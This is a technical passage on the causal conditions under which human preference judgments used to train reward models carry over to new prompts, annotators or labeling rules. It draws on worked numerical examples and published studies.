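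Taken literally, positivity is impractical for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^500 possible 100-piece responses. Even if every response had some tiny probability, we would need many votes on the same triple to estimate its judgment probability. Sun and colleagues note that a typical response appears in only one comparison. By contrast, a public leaderboard they describe ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average.

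The problem also arises outside text. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that the more variables an analyst adjusts for, the more alike two groups must be on average for overlap to hold.

A reward model therefore has to treat different texts as alike when they share the features that matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formalize this with latent features. The prompt's features, z_X, might include its topic and task type, and the response's features, z_T, might include its length, style and correctness given the prompt. Latent sufficiency is the assumption that the reward depends on the texts only through these features, so two responses with the same features get the same reward.

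The prompt's features matter because they change what people want from a response. For instance, readers may want a summary to be more concise than a short story. If the type of task only added a fixed amount to the reward of every response, it would be part of c(x) and we could ignore it.

Latent positivity then requires only that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data, whatever the exact wording. Under consistency, unconfoundedness and these two new conditions, Proposition 2 states that

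E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | Z_X = z_X, Z_T = z_T, Z'_T = z'_T],

where z'_T stands for the features of y'. To predict the vote on a triple nobody has seen, we can average the votes on triples with the same features. The proof assumes that a label depends on the difference in reward plus random noise. By sufficiency, triples with the same features have the same difference in reward and so the same average potential label. Consistency and unconfoundedness carry over from texts to features, and the two steps of the earlier proof then go through with features in place of texts.

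Suppose only three things matter: whether the task is a summary or a story, whether a response is accurate, and whether it is short. There are two types of task and four types of response, so there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations of a task and two responses. If 32,000 comparisons were spread evenly, each combination would get 1,000 votes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that in real data, complete answers are rarely short and questions about work tend to get formal answers. If every complete answer in the source data were long, we couldn't tell from the votes whether people liked the completeness or the length. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the preference is identifiable in principle but hard to estimate, as their experiment on correlated features illustrates.

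### Features that nobody observes

Sufficiency and latent positivity are both conditions on the true features, those that drive people's judgments. Nobody has a list of these features. A reward model learns its own features from the data, and it may learn length or formatting instead of what people care about.

*The Confounder Trap* (2026), which covers experiments on how readers react to an attribute of a text, sets out separate sufficiency and overlap conditions for learned features. Meeting one condition tends to make the other harder to meet. Using the entire text as the feature makes sufficiency trivial and overlap hopeless, while using only the length makes overlap easy but is plainly not sufficient. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the same trade-off when an analyst wants the effect of one attribute, such as politeness, and adjusts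 for the rest of the text. The full text already determines whether it is polite, so no text has both a polite and an impolite version to compare. The paper's remedy is to learn a representation that discards some of the information.

Setting features through an experiment is also hard. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) studies how a military background affects voters' ratings of politicians' biographies. Biographies with and without military service also differ in education, family and length. Asking a language model to write new ones doesn't solve this, because the model has learned from real texts in which these features occur together. Imai and Nakamura use the model's internal representation of each biography to adjust for the other features, but they still have to assume that military service could change while the others stayed the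 same.

Reward models usually build on a language model's internal representation too. Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a function of a known representation of this kind, which amounts to assuming latent sufficiency. High accuracy on held-out comparisons from the source data doesn't confirm this assumption, because a feature that merely accompanies the true one in that data will predict the comparisons just as well.

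### Identification under weaker conditions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker conditions may be enough when data come from several settings. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying average treatment effects. Roughly, any two explanations that fit the analyst's assumptions but imply different average outcomes must also imply different data. If the analyst can assume enough about how outcomes vary, this condition can hold even with no overlap, as when everyone above some cutoff gets a treatment and nobody below it does.

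Assuming the Bradley–Terry model can let us infer preferences between options that nobody has compared. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, but nobody has compared A with C. Under the model, each result implies a reward difference of about 1, so A's reward is about 2 higher than C's and 88% of people would prefer A to C. Without the model, the two observed results don't determine the third, and if preferences are cyclic, with most people preferring C to A, the 88% prediction is badly wrong.

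Such chains only work if the comparisons connect the items. Suppose a prompt asks for "something about autumn", and annotators compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays. We could then add any constant to every poem's score without changing any prediction on the source distribution. *ResponseRank* (2025) accordingly treats scores as meaningfully comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

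Pukdee and colleagues measure connection as a matter of degree. Their measure is low if two candidate score functions can make nearly the same predictions on the source's comparisons but differ a lot on the responses of interest. They fitted simple reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of several datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The SHP dataset was about 18 times as well connected to the test comparisons as PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly five times as well as HH-RLHF. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% for HH-RLHF. Accuracy tracked connectivity only loosely, since PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite being less connected. UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%, with less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps between the scores of the responses.

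### The preference graph

We can now draw the causal graph behind a comparison and place the four selection nodes on it.

| Variable | Arrows into it | Selection node | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator traits, a | none | S_A | Nurses replace contractors |
| Prompt, x | from a, but only if annotators write their own prompts | S_X | Tax questions replace everyday chat |
| Responses, y and y' | from x | S_Y | A new policy writes longer answers |
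| Label, l | from x, y, y' and a | S_L | New instructions put accuracy first |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's graphs also show the rewards that an annotator privately assigns to each response. Here, those rewards are part of the mechanism that produces the label, as are the screen layout and the instructions a company gives to all its annotators. A user's personal aim, such as testing whether a chatbot will say something harmful, counts as one of the traits in *a*.

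The optional arrow from a to x causes the confounding in the medical example. It opens the path x ← a → l, so a technical question is evidence that the judge is an expert. The path is blocked if a is held fixed or if prompts are assigned at random, which removes the arrow.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) instead counts only the pair of responses as the treatment. It treats the prompt as context or a confounder, since the prompt affects both what the policy writes and what people prefer. The same graph also applies here, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, which holds the prompt x fixed.

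There is no arrow from a to y or y', which assumes that the annotator's traits can affect the responses only through the prompt. A chatbot that remembers its users and adapts its answers to them would violate this assumption. There are also no dashed arcs, so a must include every trait that affects both what people ask and how they judge. If age and profession both affect these, a company that records only profession doesn't have all of a.

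## Do judgments carry over when different prompts arrive?

On the preference graph, the selection node S_X points at the prompt. It marks a change in the prompts that arrive, as when a chatbot built for everyday conversation starts getting questions about tax. The mix of annotators, how the policy answers a given prompt, and how people judge the answers all stay the same. Whether the old judgments still hold for a given prompt depends on how prompts were matched with annotators in the source.

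### When prompts don't depend on the judge

Suppose a company draws prompts from a pool and hands them to annotators at random. The graph then has no arrow from the annotator's traits, a, to the prompt, x. Every path from S_X to the label passes through the prompt, either directly (S_X → x → l) or by way of a response (S_X → x → y → l, and likewise for y'). The prompt is the middle of a chain on each path, so holding it fixed blocks them all, and

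P*(l | x, y, y') = P(l | x, y, y').

For a given prompt and pair of responses, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other therefore stays the same when the mix of prompts changes. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers to a question about mortgages, 60% will still prefer it when such questions become ten times as common.

Averages over prompts do change. Suppose annotators prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's 70% of the time in everyday chat, but only 40% of the time on tax questions. If 90% of the source's prompts are everyday chat, the new chatbot wins 67% of comparisons. If only 20% of the target's prompts are, it wins 46%. The company can work this out without collecting any new judgments, because it only has to count the target's prompts:

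P*(new chatbot wins) = Σ_x P(new chatbot wins | x) × P*(x).

Rankings of real chatbots depend on the prompts in the same way. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,500 people who held conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. In a balanced subset, each person held the same number of conversations on a free topic, on their own values and on something controversial. Zephyr-7B ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the free-topic ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Since the same people held all three kinds of conversation, a different mix of judges can't explain the change in rank.

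A reward model's test accuracy is an average over prompts, so it can fall in a new setting because hard prompts are more common there, even if the model predicts the vote on each prompt as well as before.

Direct transport only helps with prompts that could have appeared in the source data. For an unfamiliar topic, a reward model has to rely on features that the new prompts share with the old ones. If a good tax answer must reflect this year's law, but nothing in the everyday chat data depended on the date, the old judgments don't show how much people care about an answer being current. Tests of this are hard to interpret because they rarely change only the prompts. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that moving from one preference dataset to another also changes the style of the responses and how they were labeled, so a drop in accuracy can't be traced to a single cause.

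### When people judge answers to their own prompts

Chat applications that ask users to pick the better of two answers get the prompt and the judgment from the same person. There is a good reason to collect data this way. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues, users know much more about the subject of their own questions. But the graph now has an arrow from a to x, which creates the path

S_X → x ← a → l.

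The prompt is a collider on this path, so it blocks the path unless we condition on it. Computing the probability of a judgment for a given prompt means conditioning on the prompt, which opens the path and makes that probability depend on S_X.

A given question may come from a different kind of person in the target than in the source. Language skill caused the same problem in the comparison of Los Angeles and New York.

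Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are novices. Shown two answers to a technical question, experts prefer the more detailed one with probability 0.9 and novices with probability 0.3. In the source, experts write 80% of technical prompts, so the detailed answer wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the votes.

Then the company adds a button that suggests technical questions to beginners. The users are the same people as before, but experts now write only 20% of technical prompts, and the detailed answer wins

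0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of the votes.

The majority preference has reversed, even though no individual's preference has changed. Trained on the source votes, a reward model that takes only the texts as input would learn a reward difference of +1.27 in favor of detail, whereas the target votes imply −0.32.

The size of this effect depends on how closely people's traits are tied to what they ask. Kirk and colleagues let participants write their own prompts, sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, religion, ethnicity and region of birth predicted the topic. Of the estimated effects, 11% were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as chance would produce. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

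Still, Kirk and colleagues found that in 84% of small groups of closely similar prompts, the people asking were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. Demographic confounding in this dataset is therefore probably mild for most prompts. Expertise and aims may be more closely tied to the prompt than age or region is, since people ask a question because of what they know and want.

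The data also showed the other half of the path, from traits to judgments. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, in nearly the same words. Across such groups of matching prompts, people still preferred different answers.

Differences between prompts affect ratings of single answers more than they affect comparisons between answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports on models trained to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs up. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between kinds of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict ratings by detecting the kind of request, without assessing the answer. This shortcut can't predict which of two answers to the same prompt will win, because the kind of request is the same for both.

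### Randomize the prompts or record the traits

Assigning prompts at random and recording annotators' traits both deal with the open path, but they identify different quantities, as the example of experts and novices shows.

| Who votes on the two answers | Detailed answer's share, source | Detailed answer's share, target |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 90% |
| Novices | 30% | 30% |
| The people who asked the question | 78% | 42% |
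| Users drawn at random | 60% | 60% |

Randomizing the prompt and its responses identifies P(l | do(x, y, y')), the vote that would result if everyone judged these responses to this prompt. That vote is 60% in both settings. The selection node S_X points into the prompt and its responses, which are the treatment, so the corollary that let an analyst ignore a selection node on the treatment applies here.

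The 60% is the right figure for an answer that all users will read, such as an entry on a help page, but not for a chatbot that answers whoever asks. A developer who relied on it for a chatbot would favor the detailed answer, even though 58% of the people asking technical questions in the target would have preferred the other one.

Recording the traits gives the vote within each group, P(l | x, y, y', a), which is directly transportable. The company can then reweight it to the people who ask this question in the target:

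P*(l | x, y, y') = Σ_a P(l | x, y, y', a) × P*(a | x).

If experts make up 20% of those who ask, the formula gives 42%. To set the weights, the company needs to know who asks what in the target, but it needs no new judgments. If it instead uses the shares of experts and novices among all users, the same formula gives 60%. The company can therefore recover either figure from recorded traits, provided the record is complete and every group has judged the prompt in the source.

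Randomizing doesn't require a list of traits, but people must then judge answers to questions they would never ask and may not understand, which gives up the advantage of having users as annotators.

The public datasets differ in which remedy they allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares three. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and doesn't link comparisons to individual annotators, so it allows neither remedy. PRISM also has one annotator per prompt, but it includes a detailed profile of each participant, so an analyst can reweight by traits.

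The paper's dataset, Community Alignment, contains about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Its designers wrote some of the opening prompts, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which allows something close to the randomized design. After the opening turn, annotators always wrote their own prompts, so their traits again influence the prompts as the conversation goes on.

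### Helpful and harmless aims

Recording the traits fails if some group never asks certain questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how badly it fails on HH-RLHF, treating the dataset's two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, as the aims of two groups of users. The aim is a confounder in this setup, since people who want help write ordinary requests, while people checking for harm write prompts designed to provoke it.

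The original dataset doesn't show how people who want help would judge answers to the provocative prompts, or vice versa, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which other researchers had added synthetic labels for these combinations. This let them vary ρ, the share of training comparisons in which the type of prompt matches the aim. The two always match at ρ = 1, as in the original data, while at ρ = 0.5 the aim can't be predicted from the type of prompt. They built six training sets with values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, each with 30,000 comparisons split equally between the aims.

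They then trained three kinds of reward model on each set. All three received the aim behind each label but not the type of prompt, and started from the same fixed text representation from Llama 3.

The base model adds the aim to its inputs. The multihead model turns the text into a set of features without using the aim, then has a separate output for each aim. This builds in the assumption that a text's features are the same whoever judges it, and only their value to the judge differs. The adversarial model adds to the multihead design a network that predicts the aim from the features. Training favors features that predict the labels but do not let this network predict the aim. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt, which the aim stands in for, while keeping what people judge.

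The models' accuracy on unseen comparisons where the type of prompt did not match the aim was as follows.

| ρ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

All three models trained at ρ = 1 scored below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. On matching comparisons they scored between 64% and 68%, higher than the same designs trained on the fully mixed data, so a developer who tested them only on matching comparisons would have had no warning of the problem.

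A small amount of overlap helped considerably. With 10% mismatched comparisons in training, or 1,500 for each aim, the adversarial model gained more than five points on the mismatched test. With 20%, it did better than the base model did with 50%. But at ρ = 1, where training included no mismatched comparisons, the more elaborate designs lost their advantage and did slightly worse than the base model.

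All three models were given the users' aims, so the experiment measures how much missing overlap hurts even when the confounder is recorded. In real use, the aims are usually hidden as well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from past conversations. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons. The synthetic labels also limit the experiment. Even at ρ = 0.5, every model was less accurate on mismatched comparisons than on matching ones, perhaps because synthetic labels are harder to predict than human ones.

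### The same answer to a different person

A fitted model can also go wrong when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't affect anyone's judgment. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They used the 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, that call for the same answer under guidelines developed with domain experts.

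A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Demir and colleagues kept the responses that contained no demographic terms to swap and had Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model, score each one under both versions of its prompt. The average score was 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a black person, and 0.24 higher when it described a man rather than a woman. The white version got the higher score in 69% of the comparisons and the male version in 74%.

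Much of this difference comes from the free constant c(x), which doesn't affect which response wins. To isolate it, Demir and colleagues grouped responses by the version of the prompt they were written for. Responses written for the male version scored 0.38 higher under the male prompt than under the female one, while those written for the female version scored only 0.09 higher under the male prompt. If the prompts differed only in c(x), the two figures would be equal. Their average, 0.24, is the difference in c(x), and half the gap between them, about 0.15, is the bonus a response gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. For race, the bonus was 0.09.

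The bonus affects rankings. On average, the score gap between a response written for the man and one written for the woman is 0.29 larger when the prompt mentions a man than when it mentions a woman. If an ideal optimizer trained a policy on these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a difference of that size would make the odds of giving the man's response rather than the woman's about 18 times higher when the prompt mentions a man. When Demir and colleagues trained a policy on this reward model with no correction, its answers became more helpful overall but treated the groups less equally.

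If people would judge these answers the same way under both prompts, as the guidelines assume, the old judgments are still valid and the error is in the fitted model. The bonus has at least two possible sources. The model may have picked up on demographic words that happened to accompany other differences in its training data, or annotators may have preferred answers tailored to the person described. Demir and colleagues didn't collect human votes on their pairs, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

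A similar experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions and scored each answer with three reward models, adding different descriptions of the user to the prompt. When the description was of an anxious, distressed user, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while the other two models' scores fell by more than one. Harry and colleagues conclude that the models make contradictory predictions about what vulnerable users like. But they scored only one answer per question, so the shifts could come entirely from the free constant, which moves the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, and the three models might still rank any two answers to a distressed user in the same order.

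A reward model's scores should also sometimes depend on who is asking. Harry and colleagues want chatbots to reassure anxious users and get straight to the point with confident ones. If they're right, a reassuring answer should score higher, relative to a blunt one, when the user is anxious than when the user is confident.

A personal detail in a prompt can change what a correct answer contains. Someone's sex affects which cancer screenings they need, and a request for notable female filmmakers calls for different names from a request for male ones. Demir and colleagues put 379 of their 2,582 pairs in this category. They put another 466, including requests for advice before a blind date, in a category where either a tailored or a neutral answer is acceptable, and they concede that such labels rest on contestable value judgments. When a detail changes the request, it affects the label directly,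 so its effect carries over when the mix of prompts changes.

A detail in a prompt can also matter because it is evidence about the person judging the responses. A prompt that begins "I'm a cardiologist" probably comes from an expert, so a reward model fitted to users' own comparisons may correctly learn to favor technical detail after those words. Those words predict the preference because they indicate who is writing, so the pattern lasts only as long as the same kind of people write such prompts. If patients start copying that opening from a website in the hope of more reliable answers, the reward model will keep favoring technical detail for readers who can't follow it.

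## Do judgments carry over when different people judge?

When nurses replace contractors as the judges of a hospital assistant's answers, the mix of annotators changes. The selection node S_A marks this change. If the hospital also asks everyone to put accuracy before friendliness, the same person may choose differently, and S_L marks that change. A company can often correct for a new mix of people with labels it already has, but it usually needs new labels when the way people label changes.

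### A new mix of the same kinds of people

Suppose the source assigned prompts to annotators at random, so that S_A → a → l is the only path from S_A to the label. Holding the prompt and responses fixed leaves this path open, and the overall vote can change. Holding the annotator's traits fixed as well blocks it, so each group's vote is the same in both settings. Weighting the groups' votes by the target's mix gives the overall vote there:

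P*(l | x, y, y') = Σ_a P(l | x, y, y', a) × P*(a).

The same formula adjusted the Los Angeles trial for New Yorkers' ages. Suppose 85% of nurses but only 35% of laypeople prefer the shorter of two answers about a drug. If 5% of the source's annotators are nurses and the rest are laypeople, the shorter answer gets 37.5% of the votes. On a ward where 90% of the readers are nurses and the rest are patients, it would get 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%.

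But the company must have recorded every trait that affects people's judgments and is more or less common in the new group than in the source. Suppose night-shift nurses want shorter answers than day-shift nurses do, and the hospital has a larger share of night-shift nurses than the source did. If the company recorded only profession, it will get the wrong vote.

It is hard to know which traits drive people's judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes models that predict how individual people perceive texts. Models given an identifier for each annotator learned that person's views reasonably well from examples, while models given only sociodemographic attributes did not learn patterns that held for new annotators. An identifier stands for all of a person's traits at once, but the identifiers of new annotators, such as nurses at a new hospital, never appear in the source data. Age and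 education appear in both the source and the new data, but they leave out much of what drives judgments.

The company also needs to know the mix of people in the target population. A hospital has a staff list, but the operator of a public chatbot may know little about its users.

Every group in the target must also have members in the source, and preferably many. Even broad datasets can have few people in many groups. PRISM covers 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants come from the United States or the United Kingdom (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026). The other 73 countries supply fewer than 900 people, an average of about 12 each.

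Even a large group's judgments reveal little about its members' values if the responses they judged were too much alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and checked which values their answers expressed. On average, a set of four answers from one model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Believers and atheists could vote the same way on such answers and still disagree about one that offers a grieving person the comfort of faith.

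### A new way of labeling

S_L points directly at the label, and no set of recorded variables can block a direct arrow. The source labels therefore don't constrain how annotators in the target would vote. For example, if 62% of annotators picked the friendlier of two answers when told to choose the more helpful one, any share from 0% to 100% might pick it when told to put accuracy first.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset gives an idea of how large the difference can be. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fitted one reward model to its helpfulness labels and another to its harmlessness labels, then tested both on unseen helpfulness labels. The helpfulness model matched 72.6% of them and the harmlessness model 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The two halves of the dataset also contain different prompts, which probably accounts for some of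 the gap.

An extra assumption about how judgments changed can make the old labels usable. Suppose a new interface rushes annotators, so that 20% of them click at random while the rest judge as before. An 80% vote for one option then becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and the company can convert every old vote in the same way. But it still has to learn what share of annotators click at random, which usually means collecting some new labels.

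Replacing human annotators with a language model also changes how labels are made. The model probably doesn't judge like a blend of human groups, so reweighting human votes by demographic group is unlikely to reproduce its labels. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four tasks and found no clear lean toward any gender, race or level of education. Even where a model agreed significantly more with one group than another, its probability of agreeing with either stayed between 46% and 55%. Agreement with people depended on the model, the wording of its prompt and the difficulty of the task, so a new version of the AI judge or its prompt can change the labels again.

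Whether a difference belongs to S_A or S_L depends partly on what the source contains. If a company collected labels under two sets of instructions, it can record the instructions as a variable, so that switching between them only changes the mix. If nobody from Japan judged anything in the source, switching to judges from Japan has the same effect as new instructions, because no old label shows how people there choose.

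### One score for several kinds of people

Most reward models take only the prompt and the response as input, so they give a single score to an answer that nurses and laypeople value differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, the labeling criterion or the day of the week.

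When context is hidden, or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for some other reason, an ideal fit ranks responses by their average chance of beating a rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the source compares all pairs equally often, this ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by their actual averages.

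*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people's favorite colors. Adapted to responses, the example has 60% of annotators preferring A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The fitted model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A.

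| Comparison | True vote | Model fitted to all three pairs | Model fitted to A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | not compared |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | not compared |

If the company drops C from the comparisons, the order of A and B reverses and A wins, even though every pairwise vote is the same as before. With an ideal optimizer and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the scores fitted to all three pairs would multiply a policy's odds of writing B rather than A by about 21, while the scores fitted without C would multiply its odds of writing A rather than B by about 58. Fitting separate scores for the two groups would avoid the reversal, because neither group's own ranking of A and B depends on C.

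Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the fitted scores. If the source in the example also contains three paraphrases of A, then B is compared four times as often with a response it usually loses to. A's average win rate is then 54% and B's is 52%, so A ranks above B. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors. This corrects for the paraphrases, but C can still affect how A and B rank.

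Annotators who understood the Borda count could exploit it. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have an incentive to misreport this way. A company that explains how it uses the votes could therefore change how people label.

Comparisons also don't reveal how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose reading about the grants makes 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off. The average user gains 1.2 units, but users would vote 80 to 20 against including the information. If the 20% gained only one unit, the vote would be the same, but the average user would lose 0.6 units. No algorithm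 can distinguish these two populations using comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for people who choose with some randomness, even with only two types of annotator and two responses.

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues contrast a population in which everyone is indifferent with one split evenly between strong opposing views. With one comparison per person, the vote is 50–50 in both. But if each person judges the same pair twice, indifferent people will give matching answers only half the time, while people with firm views will nearly always repeat their answer. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how people choose, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of annotator types.

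### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response's value, the fitted scores still rank responses by their average value. Distortions in the ranking come from more structured disagreement, such as when some people love a long answer and others hate it.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of these pairs to work out why the annotators disagreed, and found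 that some disagreements had more than one cause.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Reward models can predict a clear winner even when annotators don't see one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public model, gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and 76% when most of them had called a tie.

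In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of judgments in the same two datasets, so their results aren't independent evidence. For 43% of HelpSteer2's responses, helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were at least two points apart. Chance alone could produce that figure, for example if four people each independently gave a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. In that case, only about 5% of responses would get both 2s and 4s but no 3s, whereas Wang and colleagues found separate clusters of ratings for 28%.

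They also trained a reward model that outputs a range of possible ratings for each response. These ratings formed separate clusters for 38% of the responses on which people nearly agreed, and for 63% of those that got both low and high ratings. The model's only input is the text, so the text must carry some information about where people will disagree, and the disagreement can't come only from noise that is the same for every response.

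### Countries and demographic groups

Reward models may agree with some countries' annotators more than others. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested an off-the-shelf reward model on the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries. The model matched 64% of choices in South Africa but only 52% in Mexico, barely better than guessing. Further training on each country's labels raised accuracy in Mexico to 61% and the seven-country average from 58.6% to 62.1%, but lowered accuracy in South Africa to 62%. The local labels taught the model about PRISM's conversations as well as national tastes, so either could explain the average gain.

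People's values differ by country. Agarwal and colleagues could tell which of five countries a person came from with 89% accuracy using that person's answers to a values survey, compared with 20% for guessing. But people from the same country can still disagree widely. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to each of 41 unrelated questions. Counting someone's yeses then identifies their country about 90% of the time, although two fifths of each population disagree with their own majority on each question. *Cultivating Pluralism* reports a survey of 15,000 people that found wide variation in values within each of five countries. Country is therefore worth recording, but reweighting by country alone will miss much of what affects judgments.

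*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven public reward models' scores for the possible answers to 493 American survey questions with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others, but they tended to match the same groups best, and their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with less educated people from the American South. Switching from one of these models to another would therefore do little for the groups they match worst. Part of the pattern may come from the method, which converts scores into percentages. A model that scores all answers nearly equally will appear closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided.

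Developers could try describing the user in the prompt, but Elle found no evidence that this steered the models away from their biases. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested an easier case, in which the prompt makes clear what kind of answer the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt to suit each response. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Among 24 reward models, the best scores were 70% for choosing the right response from a pair and 49% for choosing it from all four. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. The right response is the one the prompt was written to suit, rather than one that people chose, so the benchmark measures how well reward models follow a stated preference and can't show whether they know what any group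 prefers.

### Answers without a settled preference

Reweighting assumes that annotators have preferences to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. They cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Annotators without an opinion still have to choose something, and others form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

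Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, when the same person rated two equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were.

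Leaving S_L off the diagram means assuming that people with given traits choose between given texts with the same probability in both settings. Random answers don't violate this assumption by themselves. If 30% of annotators answer at random and 80% of the others choose A, A gets 71% of the votes, and it will get 71% again if the share of random answers stays the same. Among nurses who all have firm opinions, A might get 80%. Reweighting by traits can't correct the difference if the traits don't predict who answers at random.

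Preferences that people form on the spot are a bigger threat to the assumption, because they can depend on wording, order and layout, so any redesign of the labeling page may change the labels. Annotators may also interpret the criterion differently. If some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, each annotator's labels can be consistent even though the two groups are measuring different things.

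The best reply is that stable probabilities are enough, even if individual answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Their evidence also comes from ratings, which may be less stable than comparisons. Someone in a generous mood might rate everything 20 points higher than last week and still make the same choice from every pair.

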